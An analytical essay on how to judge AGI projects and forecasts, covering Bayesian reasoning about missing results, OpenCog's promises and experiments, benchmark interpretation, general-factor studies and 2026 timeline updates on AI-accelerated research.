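Here *p* is the initial chance that the approach is sound, *a* is the probability that a sound project would have no results yet, and *b* is the same probability for an unsound project. The 2011 argument raises *a*, but a lack of results would be completely uninformative only if *a* were as high as *b*.

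Someone unsure about the argument should use a value in between. If *a* is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5, its average is 0.7 and the result is about 23%. The studies that removed parts from language agents support the lower value, because most of the losses were moderate, but an architecture like OpenCog might behave differently.

The argument also makes success less convincing. If there are 300 sound projects and 700 unsound ones, and 10% of the sound projects and 2% of the unsound ones have impressive results, that makes 30 sound projects and 14 unsound ones. A project with such a result then has a 68% chance of being sound. If half of the sound projects have impressive results, the chance rises to 91%. A team that tells funders not to expect much from a good design at this stage therefore gives them more reason to suspect luck or gaming when an impressive result does appear.

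The protection should also shrink as a project approaches its own completion date. The figure for unsound projects stays at 98% throughout the table.

| Stage of the project | Sound projects with nothing to show | Chance that a project with nothing to show is sound |
|---|---:|---:|
| Early | 90% | 28% |
| Midway | 50% | 18% |
| Close to the stated date | 20% | 8% |
| After the stated date | 5% | 2% |

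A deadline for results is a useful check only if it stays fixed. A team that moves it back every few years can claim to be at an early stage indefinitely. Sound projects run late too, so one missed deadline is not conclusive, but a long series of them is more likely if the approach is unsound.

None of this helps a funder choose between architectures. If ten projects start with the same chance of being sound and all have the same excuse, a lack of results lowers that chance equally for each, so the funder needs some other kind of evidence.

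### Evidence that could count instead

In reply to the 2012 criticism, Goertzel wrote that tests of incremental progress often depend on a theory. The Wright brothers' wind tunnel tests, he said, were meaningful to the brothers but not to sceptics who doubted their partly rigorous, partly intuitive understanding of aerodynamics. His team likewise saw progress in its current work, which used logical inference to combine navigation with building structures where useful, though people with other theories might see none.

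The comparison supports a stricter standard than the one Goertzel drew from it. In 1901 the Wrights' glider produced much less lift than they had calculated from published data. They built a wind tunnel, measured the forces on many small model wings, and used the results to design a glider that flew far better in 1902. Powered flight followed in December 1903. The measurements could have come out badly for their designs, anyone with a similar tunnel could have repeated them without sharing the brothers' beliefs about how to build an aeroplane, and the brothers soon had to produce something that flew.

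Judging progress from within a theory is therefore most useful when the theory predicts a number beforehand. Builders who expect two parts to help each other can predict how much adding one will improve the system and on which tasks, then run the system with and without it. An outsider can check the gain if the software and tasks are public. Only someone who accepts the theory will regard the gain as a step toward AGI, but a series of failed predictions should worry people whether or not they accept it.

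Outsiders can also check a learning curve, which plots a system's score against its training or the number of its parts, if the test stays the same. Steep synergy makes early scores low, but a large test can reveal progress that a small one would miss. In the earlier example where abilities depend on groups of five parts, a system with five parts scores 0.4% and one with six scores about 2.4%. On a test of 50 questions, the difference is about one correct answer. On a test of 5,000, it is about 20 correct answers against 120. If the builders kept adding parts and the curve stayed flat on a very large test year after year, missing parts would be hard to accept as the explanation.

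Outsiders can most easily check a commitment to produce a particular result by a stated point, because they don't need to know how the system works internally. The point can be a date, or an amount of money or labour. A promise that holds only "with reasonable funding" is nearly impossible to check unless the team names the sum. The builders' own sense that the design is coming together is least useful to outsiders because, though it may be well founded, nobody else can test it.

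### What OpenCog's builders promised

Before OpenCog, Goertzel worked on a system called Webmind in the late 1990s and then on the Novamente Cognition Engine. Large parts of Novamente became the open-source OpenCog in 2008. Its successor, OpenCog Hyperon, is a redesign built almost from scratch on similar principles.

Goertzel has often given dates. The New Atlantis reported from the 2009 Singularity Summit that he had titled a 2006 talk "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", meaning a transformation of the world by machines smarter than people. In 2009 he said that seven years were left, which again pointed to 2016, but added that the original ten had assumed a real effort. OpenCog's roadmap once listed full human-level AGI for 2019 to 2021.

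Mind Matters reported in *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020) that in July 2020 Goertzel thought his company could "fairly likely" reach human-level AGI in five to seven years if it raised reasonable funding for its work on Hyperon. That period ends in mid-2027, so it has not quite expired. Shapira's 2026 interview, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, gives Goertzel's date for AGI as 2029.

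Because Goertzel's 2016 date was conditional, nobody can call it a failed prediction without deciding whether the world "really tried". But he was once much more specific. In an online discussion of OpenCog's design, he estimated that $10 million a year for a decade would be ample to find out, with reasonable certainty, whether the design was adequate for human-level AGI. He thought that as little as $1.5 million a year might produce amazing results within three years, given great care and not too much bad luck. He gave a sum and a period, which is close to the kind of commitment a funder needs, but he didn't say what results would count as amazing.

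### What they built and measured

*OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that Novamente and OpenCog had limited results. Novamente had produced research papers and some limited uses in language processing and signal analysis. OpenCog ran in the background of a few applications, including Grace, an eldercare robot, where it handled some aspects of meaning and memory alongside language models. OpenCog was hard to use and scale up, and much slower than modern neural network software. Goertzel says in the paper that the project had "pretty much failed" to attract a large community of developers. He gave a similar account on The Jim Rutt Show, where he mentioned some cool prototypes and the back ends of a few commercial systems. He said his team began again because the world had changed and the team had learned a lot.

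In 2014 the project's medium-term aim was a system broadly comparable to a young child in a virtual or robotic preschool. Nine years later, Goertzel and colleagues wrote that the existing Hyperon systems lacked many aspects of general intelligence found in ordinary one-year-olds. They planned an early release of the software for about the end of March 2024. Outsiders can check whether software is released on time, but that doesn't test its intelligence. The team's proposed demonstrations would have been more informative. One was to give the language models that control robots' conversation a memory that Hyperon could rewrite. Testers could then compare the conversations with and without that memory.

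The builders had also implemented less of the theory than its long written description might suggest. *From here to AGI*, by Goertzel and Yu, described complex AGI architectures as "partially implemented and inadequately tested". Three years later, *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* said that OpenCog did not yet systematically control its main reasoning, learning and attention processes through the common mathematical framework in which Goertzel had described them. His team planned to convert them in 2017 and 2018. Since nobody had fully built the system that was supposed to show cognitive synergy, OpenCog's weak results are poor evidence against the theory. They are better evidence about whether this project could finish such a system.

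The team ran one test that could count as evidence. OpenCog has a logic component, which draws uncertain conclusions from the system's stored knowledge, and an attention component, which marks some items as important so that the logic component processes them first. When the logic component finds something surprising, it raises the importance of the items involved. According to the theory, each component should help the other.

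Harrigan, Goertzel and colleagues (2014), in *Guiding Probabilistic Logical Inference with Nonlinear Dynamical Attention Allocation*, tested OpenCog's logic and attention components together on two standard problems. The first was to estimate people's chances of cancer from information about smoking and friendships. The logic component gave Edward 62%, Anna 50%, and Bob and Frank 45% each. An established method, Markov logic networks, ranked them in nearly the same order, with estimates of 75%, 65%, 50% and 45%. The second problem was to sort research papers by subject. Simple statistical methods are right about 66% of the time on this problem, and human raters agree with one another on 72%, but the paper gives no score for OpenCog. The attention component added little on either problem, though Harrigan and colleagues predicted that it would help on problems with a lot of irrelevant information.

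Goertzel, Belachew and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling combinatorial explosion in inference via synergy with nonlinear-dynamical attention allocation*, tested that prediction by adding random smokers and their friends to the cancer problem. With both components running, the number of cycles needed to reach the right conclusions stayed in roughly the same range as the researchers added people. With the logic alone, the system failed to reach them once the number of extra people was appreciable, because it spent its time on pointless inferences.

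This was a real but small success for the theory. The team had made the prediction two years earlier, the experiment could have contradicted it, and removing one part disabled the other, as steep synergy would require. But the researchers designed the problem to need an attention mechanism, and they adjusted that mechanism along the way, partly by limiting it to 30 items at a time. They compared the pair with the logic alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether a much simpler way of ignoring irrelevant people would have worked as well. According to the 2011 argument, an unfinished AGI will lose that comparison. The experiment also tested only two components on a toy problem, not a whole architecture on hard ones.

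By 2023 Goertzel had also changed his view of what general methods could achieve before reaching AGI. In the Hyperon paper he says that AGI-oriented methods are now sometimes better than simple narrow techniques for practical problems, even when time and resources are severely limited. He adds that the project needs exciting interim products to attract developers. This is hard to reconcile with the 2011 advice not to worry much about intermediate results. If general methods can already outperform narrow ones on practical problems, a sound project has more opportunity to produce results early, and a lack of them is stronger evidence against a project than it was in 2011.

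### Goertzel on language models

Language models allow a comparison that wasn't possible in 2011, because they are general systems that produced useful results while still incomplete. Goertzel doesn't think they lead to AGI by themselves. The Hyperon paper says that human-level AGI will "defy achievement via simplistic cognitive architectures", among which it includes language models and anything centred on them. It proposes combining language models with Hyperon to make up for their weakness in complex multi-step reasoning and fundamental creativity.

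Goertzel held to the main point in 2026. The AGI Society's *AGI-26 Confirms Keynote Speakers and Expanded Lineup for San Francisco Conference* (2026) quotes him as saying that serious AGI researchers understand that scaling up language models will not produce full human-level AGI. In his essay *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, he also calls the underlying networks wasteful because they store many slightly different copies of the same thing.

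At the same time, Goertzel (2026), in *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*, forecast that AI would contribute to long-unsolved mathematical problems, possibly including progress on the Clay Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. In Electronic Specifier's copy of the article, he called human-level AGI in 2026 possible but not probable, and named Hyperon among the approaches that might achieve it.

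The mathematical forecast came true in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge and Claude settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Clay problems, with a proof reported by Understanding AI. Goertzel was right about what AI would do, but the AI was a general language model, and the proof required long multi-step reasoning, a weakness of such models for which the Hyperon paper had presented Hyperon as a possible remedy. He can still argue that these models lack something essential, such as lasting memory, and their success doesn't show that OpenCog's approach is unsound. But it does show that at least one route toward general AI produces strong results long before the system is complete, so not every general approach has to go without results during development.

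In September 2026, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, suggested that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, objected in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) that neither had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. It then compared GPT-6 Astra with tests that researchers had proposed. This is consistent with the 2011 essay, which accepted tests of a finished AGI. But it would be equally fair to ask Hyperon's developers which result they expect, by when, and what they would conclude if it did not appear.

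### Whether the work was underfunded

Goertzel's dates were conditional on funding, so it matters whether the funding came. Without it, even a sound design would have produced few results, however much time had passed.

*Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, by Peter Voss and Mlađan Jovanović, argues that the field starved such projects of resources. Of tens of thousands of AI researchers, they say, only a tiny number work directly on AGI, meaning work that is an identified step in a detailed plan to achieve it. Academics need publications, and companies need impressive demonstrations, or a win over people at some game, to secure their next round of funding. Voss and Jovanović call the result the "Narrow AI Trap", in which a project that set out to build general intelligence drifts toward whatever will improve its benchmark scores soonest. They also think the success of statistical methods filled the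 field with experts who find it hard to see what a mind needs. Goertzel made a similar criticism in 2020, saying, according to Mind Matters, that Google and Microsoft were burning up resources on "intellectual dead ends".

The incentives that Voss and Jovanović describe are real, and they make a lack of funding weak evidence that a design is bad. A funder who rewards only quick results will reject slow but sound projects along with hopeless ones. Voss has a stake in the question, since he works at AIGO.ai and the paper recommends an architecture that he and Jovanović designed. That doesn't make their description of the incentives wrong.

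There is also a good case that funders judged this work fairly. Voss and Jovanović themselves say that cognitive architectures, the family of designs that includes OpenCog, had been developed for decades without showing enough commercial promise. They generally blame the designs, which they consider too modular, too inefficient and lacking a deep theory of learning. Goertzel and colleagues attribute OpenCog's small community partly to software that was hard to use. On the AGI mailing list in 2024, one participant said that OpenCog had never integrated its language, vision and logic parts despite years of effort. Another thought the project had wasted about a decade trying to learn formal grammar while other researchers succeeded by training networks to predict words.

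The claim that narrow results attracted the funding also fits the 2010s better than the 2020s. Since then, investors have put enormous sums into language models, which their makers intend to be general. Early versions lost to specialised systems on many tests, but each generation was visibly better than the last, which was enough to attract funding for the next. Voss and Jovanović wrote in 2023 that language models fundamentally lacked robust reasoning and were extremely unlikely to grow into AGI with minor enhancements. The claim about reasoning has held up poorly, and funders who backed the models anyway got systems that do research mathematics.

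The dispute greatly affects the probabilities. In the illustrative example, a well-funded project that has passed its stated date with nothing to show has about a 2% chance of being sound. If there is instead an even chance that the project never had enough money to get past its early stage, the probability that a sound project would have no results is halfway between 5% and 90%, or 47.5%, and the chance that this one is sound is about 17%. A lack of money can keep the hypothesis plausible, but it can't raise the chance above the initial 30%, because an experiment that nobody funded isn't evidence for either side. An outsider could settle the matter for OpenCog only by knowing whether work on the design ever received the $1.5 million a year that Goertzel thought might be enough.

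A design can be worth testing even when there is little reason to believe it will work. Goertzel's larger figure is $100 million over a decade, about a thousandth of the hundred-billion-dollar computing commitments he criticises in the OpenBGI essay. AGI would be valuable enough that even a 2% chance of success might justify spending that much. But dozens of other teams with no results could make the same argument, and no funder can pay for all of them. A funder could instead pay in stages, with each payment depending on a gain that the team had predicted and someone outside the team had measured.

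## What benchmark comparisons tell a forecaster

Unlike a funder, who judges one project at a time, a forecaster has to estimate when anyone will build AGI. If the 2011 argument is right, low scores and lost contests are weak evidence that AGI is far away, because a system could do badly on tests until shortly before it was complete.

Suppose the builders of the invented ten-part system add one part a year, and its abilities depend on groups of five parts. In the seventh year its score rises from about 2% to 8%, and it will reach 100% three years later. A forecaster who expects the same gain every year will predict another 15 years, while one who expects the score to keep multiplying by 3.5 will predict about two. When synergy is this steep, forecasters who agree about every score can still disagree by more than a decade about the finish date. If abilities depend only on pairs of parts, assuming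 equal yearly gains leads to a forecast of four years, which is only one year too long.

### No fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the research institute MIRI, also expected little warning, but for reasons that don't depend on synergy. He predicted in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) that nothing short of a working AGI would convince everyone that AGI was near.

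The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored the smoke. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it lets people leave without looking foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Yudkowsky expected the signs of AGI to be like smoke, in that people could always explain them away.

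He also doubted that experts would interpret the signs correctly. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. People who can't see how to build something feel much the same whether it is fifty years away or two. To know that AGI is decades off, they would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard each would be to develop.

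Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known researchers, most of whom thought AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One example they gave was a score of 80% on Winograd schemas, puzzles that require working out what a pronoun refers to. The best recent result had been 50% to 60%, but within months a new method came much closer to 80%.

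A reader's comment on the essay shows that a forecast can stay the same even when the forecaster reasons well. Someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even when the next roll will be a 1. If AGI depends on a discovery that could come at any time, the best estimate of when AGI will arrive may be just as uninformative until that discovery is made.

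Goertzel and Wigmore attribute the lack of warning to the system's missing parts, which keep its scores low. Yudkowsky attributes it to observers' ignorance and social caution, so his argument could hold even if scores rose smoothly. In their 2011 essay, Goertzel and Wigmore advise developers not to worry much about a lack of results, while Yudkowsky tells people concerned about the dangers of AGI to start working on those dangers without waiting for a sign.

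The dispute in September 2026 over whether AGI had already arrived fits his prediction that people would not agree.

### Scores that rose in steps

The scores of today's general models have risen in stages rather than all at once. Even the jump on ARC-AGI-3 included several intermediate scores in the standard harness.

Many forecasters have used the time horizon, a measure published by the research organisation METR. It is the length of task, judged by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. In 2025, CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days* put the doubling time at about seven months and extrapolated to a full day of intellectual work by early 2027. By April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported shorter estimates of four to four and a half months. The length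 of task grows about 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and eightfold if it doubles every four.

This is a good reply to the claim that a general system will show no sign of progress until it is nearly finished. A forecaster who followed the trend had years of warning that something was changing, though not of how much further it had to go. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that publishes the *Timelines Update* series. He wanted to know when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. He had assumed that the AI would first need a three-year time horizon at an 80% success rate. After seeing Anthropic's Opus 4.6, he lowered the requirement to one year. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

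In August the group moved away from this method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponded to full automation of coding. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. The measurements are also becoming less dependable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of METR's November review, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

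Outsiders may also see the steps late. Yudkowsky argued that the date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, while most forecasters have only average knowledge. According to Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described in October 2026 a conversation with someone at Anthropic who expected AI to beat humans at AI research within nine months. Patel asked whether the reason was a new model or an evaluation, and the person could not say. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone who looks only at released models can claim progress hasn't sped up apart from one jump, but that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

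An AI may also gain abilities at different times, which could shorten the warning further. Another commenter on the fire-alarm essay imagined an AI that needs three human-level abilities and gains them one by one. The first two keep improving, so they may be far above human level by the time it gains the third. The system would then go quickly from visibly incomplete to better than people at most things.

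### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake of treating every impressive result as a step toward AGI. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, lists this first among four fallacies that she thinks make predictions about AI overconfident. Hubert Dreyfus, borrowing a term from the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, called it the first-step fallacy: the belief that AI research has been inching along a continuum that ends in true AI, so any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress.

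Mitchell credits Hubert Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, with comparing claims of progress in AI to the claim that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Each branch does bring the monkey closer, and a measurement of its height would be accurate. The mistake is to assume that climbing can cover the rest of the distance. Hubert Dreyfus thought the unexpected obstacle for AI was common sense.

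Mitchell cites Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3 as systems that people described as first steps toward general AI. Deep Blue's methods led to better chess programs, whereas developers enlarged and extended GPT-3's method to build systems that now write software and prove theorems. Some such systems really are first steps, and the fallacy is to assume that one is without a reason to think its method will extend to other tasks. In 2021 people already had one such reason in GPT-3's case, since it attempted many kinds of task without retraining.

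Many people in the AI industry have mistaken progress on narrow tasks for progress toward general AI. In Burry, Clark and colleagues' *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark recalls that in 2017 most people expected general AI to come from training agents from scratch on harder and harder tasks, such as the games StarCraft and Dota 2. The agents became superhuman at what they had trained on but did not become general. A forecaster who plotted their scores would have seen rapid progress in an approach that did not lead to general AI. The work was not wasted, though, because Clark says developers are building agents again, this time on top of large pretrained models.

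Benchmark names encourage the fallacy. One well-known test of text processing is called General Language Understanding Evaluation. When machines outscored people on tests like it, newspapers reported that computers read better than humans. Mitchell objects that such tests cover very limited versions of the abilities they are named after, and that models can often find statistical shortcuts to the answers.

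### Marcus's objection

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026) make the same case against current language models in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to an essay in *Nature* that said AI had already reached human-level intelligence. They argue that benchmarks remove the context of real work, that companies train models on material closely resembling the tests, and that systems performing well under test conditions can get worse when those conditions change slightly.

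A deeper objection to benchmark comparisons is that the same behaviour can come from different processes. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs that contain people, including photographs they have never seen, but this doesn't show that pigeons reason flexibly. In one experiment, language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as human judges did. However, the people became less confident when the evidence was thin or conflicting, while the models stayed confident, a difference that a score for agreement would not show.

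Some of their supporting evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That is a forecast, and slow adoption by firms could limit productivity gains even if the technology were very general. They also discount AI's solutions to open mathematical problems, partly because some of those problems had gone unsolved because they were obscure. This was reasonable in early 2026, but the same argument would not apply to a solution of the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians have tried to prove.

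The argument about processes doesn't depend on those examples, but Quattrociocchi and colleagues limit it themselves by saying that general intelligence would presumably bring strong benchmark performance. If so, a strong performance must raise the probability that a system is general, by an amount that depends on how often systems without generality do equally well. Suppose the initial probability is 10% and every general system would get a high score. If half of the other systems would get one too, a high score raises the probability only to 18%. If just 5% of them would, it rises to 69%. The dispute is therefore largely about how easily a system without general intelligence could produce a particular result.

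### Why the same score can mislead both ways

Forecasters can put AGI too early or too late because a benchmark score doesn't show how a system achieved it. A system can score low with nearly all the abilities a task needs, as the ARC-AGI-3 replays showed, or with none of them, so forecasters who take low scores at face value tend to put AGI too late. They tend to put it too early when they take high scores at face value, since a high score can come from general ability or from a method that works only on that test.

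Yudkowsky noticed that the first impressive results in any period are especially likely to mislead in the second way. Suppose researchers think ten tasks are equally hard, but one has an easy solution nobody has noticed. Machines will probably solve that task first, and people will credit them with an ability they didn't need. He thought this had happened with chess, where Deep Blue's victory mostly taught people that a machine could play well with techniques that did not generalise easily.

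He drew a different lesson from AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a leading Go player in 2016. It seemed to him to apply fairly general techniques to one game, so he took it as a sign that existing methods would go further toward generality than he had expected. He had to read how the programs worked to learn this, since both contests ended with a machine beating a champion.

### When many scores rise together

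A forecaster who can't inspect a system can still learn something from the range of tests it does well on. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, argue that matching people in one domain, such as coding or translation, shows only specialised competence under well-defined conditions. They add that a single model today can work in more contexts than earlier superhuman software could. If scores on many tests rise and fall together, a result on one test predicts results on the others.

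Researchers have checked this with factor analysis and related methods, which look for a few hidden quantities that account for the differences between models. In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, David Ilić (2023) analysed 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another. A single factor accounted for 85% of the variance in their scores. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Yangjun Ruan and two co-authors (2024) used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most from model to model. That combination explained nearly 80% of the variance across roughly 100 public models.

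Later work mostly supports this. In *metabench* (2025), Alex Kipnis and colleagues used results from more than 5,000 models to cut six benchmarks to less than 3% of their questions. A single factor behind the remaining questions correlated at 0.94 with a model's total score on the original benchmarks. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI (2025) also found one dominant dimension, and a second that separated models good at acting as agents from those good at vision and mathematics. But Ryan Burnell and three co-authors studied 29 models on 27 tasks in 2023 and concluded that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling) fitted the results better than one.

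In people, a general factor typically accounts for about 40% to 50% of the variance in scores on a diverse set of mental tests. The higher figures for language models don't mean the models have more general intelligence. Most of these benchmarks are text questions with definite answers, while human test batteries also cover abilities such as memory and speed. The models sampled also range from tiny to very large.

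Differences in scale can create a common factor even if no ability helps another. Suppose ten unrelated skills all improve with the amount of training, which accounts for 80% of the variation in each score, and independent chance accounts for the rest. Any two scores will have a correlation of 0.8, and a single factor will explain (1 + 9 × 0.8)/10, or 82%, of the variance. Ruan's team found that the main component rose predictably with computing power within each family of models. Ilić found a correlation of 0.49 between the factor and model size, so size alone explains about a quarter of the factor's variation. But models also differ in training data and methods.

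The pattern is also exaggerated because many of the larger leaderboard's 1,232 entries were modified copies of the same few base models, leaving far fewer independent cases. Developers also work on many benchmarks at once. A company that buys training data for mathematics, coding and science will see all three scores rise, though each gain came from a separate purchase.

The reason benchmark scores rise together may not matter for a short-term forecast. If companies keep scaling up their models and buying data for every popular test, the scores will keep rising together. The reason matters when a forecaster wants to predict performance on work that no benchmark covers and no company has paid to improve. Experiments that train a model on one task and test it on another are better evidence for such predictions. In one such experiment, practice on one robot benchmark raised a model's success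 on a second.

The Epoch Capabilities Index builds the assumption of a single ability into a forecasting tool. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that places test-takers and questions on one scale. In a common form of the model, the expected score is

*score* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If *a* is 1, a model whose capability is two units above the difficulty scores 88%. As the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, this lets us compare models that took different tests, including old tests that newer models have saturated.

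The index score is only as general as the tests used to fit it. Anthropic has its own version of the index, with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and the two versions have given different results for recent progress. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks, while advanced mathematics has more influence on Epoch's. How to weight the tests is an old problem, and it now affects estimates of how fast AI is improving.

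### How forecasters reason

An older method relies on researchers' own estimates of progress instead of benchmarks. Starting in 2012, the economist Robin Hanson informally asked experienced AI researchers how far their subfield had come toward human-level ability in the previous 20 years. About a dozen answered, typically saying 5% to 10% of the way, with no noticeable acceleration. At that pace, covering the whole distance would take two to four centuries.

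Hanson's respondents knew their fields well and could ignore results they considered tricks. But the calculation assumes that a subfield's progress can be meaningfully measured as a percentage, that its pace will stay constant, and that subfields will advance separately. Language models contradicted the last two assumptions. One method brought rapid gains in translation, question answering, programming and mathematics within a few years, and a specialist in 2012 could hardly have included it in an estimate of past progress.

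The AI Futures Project's update of 10 November 2026 relied mainly on evidence about the speed of research at one company. After an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

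They then used several methods to estimate when AI would become a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning roughly that a company would rather use AI alone than the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
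| Extrapolation of the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Several of the methods depend on the same company's figures, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

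METR's main estimate is a trend in benchmark scores. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. A milestone three years away at the old pace would be about 19 months away at 1.9 times that pace, 26 months at 1.4 times and 33 months at 1.1 times.

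The index could also overstate the change. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of an earlier Anthropic model, suggested that the company might optimise more heavily for its own internal benchmarks. METR had other evidence, including interviews and staff reports of their own productivity, but says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take part of the conclusion on trust. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, called for far more and better concrete evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and wonders why one set of points on a graph changed so many people's views so much.

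Patel reasoned largely from mathematics. In 2023 he asked the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be AGI. Sanderson answered that it would be one more benchmark. In a second interview, *Grant Sanderson* (2026), Patel conceded that Sanderson had been right. He asked how long such narrowness could last, and whether an AI that solved a Millennium Prize problem might still be unable to do many ordinary jobs.

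By 13 November, Dwarkesh Patel expected the speed of progress in mathematics to carry over to AI development, as the title of his essay, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, indicates. He said that AI as good as the best humans at AI research was a couple of years away, possibly a couple of months, according to Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*. He expected AI to match the best experts in every field in 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away.

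This inference holds only if AI research shares the features that made rapid progress in mathematics possible. Because software can check formal proofs, developers can reward a model for correct work without paying an expert to read it. Parts of AI research can be checked in a similar way, for example by measuring whether a program runs faster, but there is no such check for deciding which question deserves a year of work.

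Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make that difference central to *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended tasks, and most evaluations of automated research use the easily verified kind. METR's estimate also concerns well-specified tasks. When AI agents wrote complete research papers for a study published in July, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected them.

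The rejections are good evidence that the agents of mid-2026 could not do open-ended research alone. They are much weaker evidence about 2027, for the reason Goertzel and Wigmore gave. An agent might do every stage of a project well except choosing what to investigate, and reviewers would still reject its paper. In robot control, a similar verdict had already gone out of date quickly. Patel's evidence could instead overstate general progress, since mathematics may have advanced first because it is so easy to check.

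Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended tests regularly with newer models. Those results could help decide between the two views better than another record in mathematics would, especially if reviewers record each paper's faults as well as whether they would accept it. If papers kept failing for the same reason while scores on verifiable tasks rose, that would support the idea of a lasting gap. If reviewers instead found fewer serious faults in each new set of papers, that would be a warning that the gap might not last, even before they accepted one.
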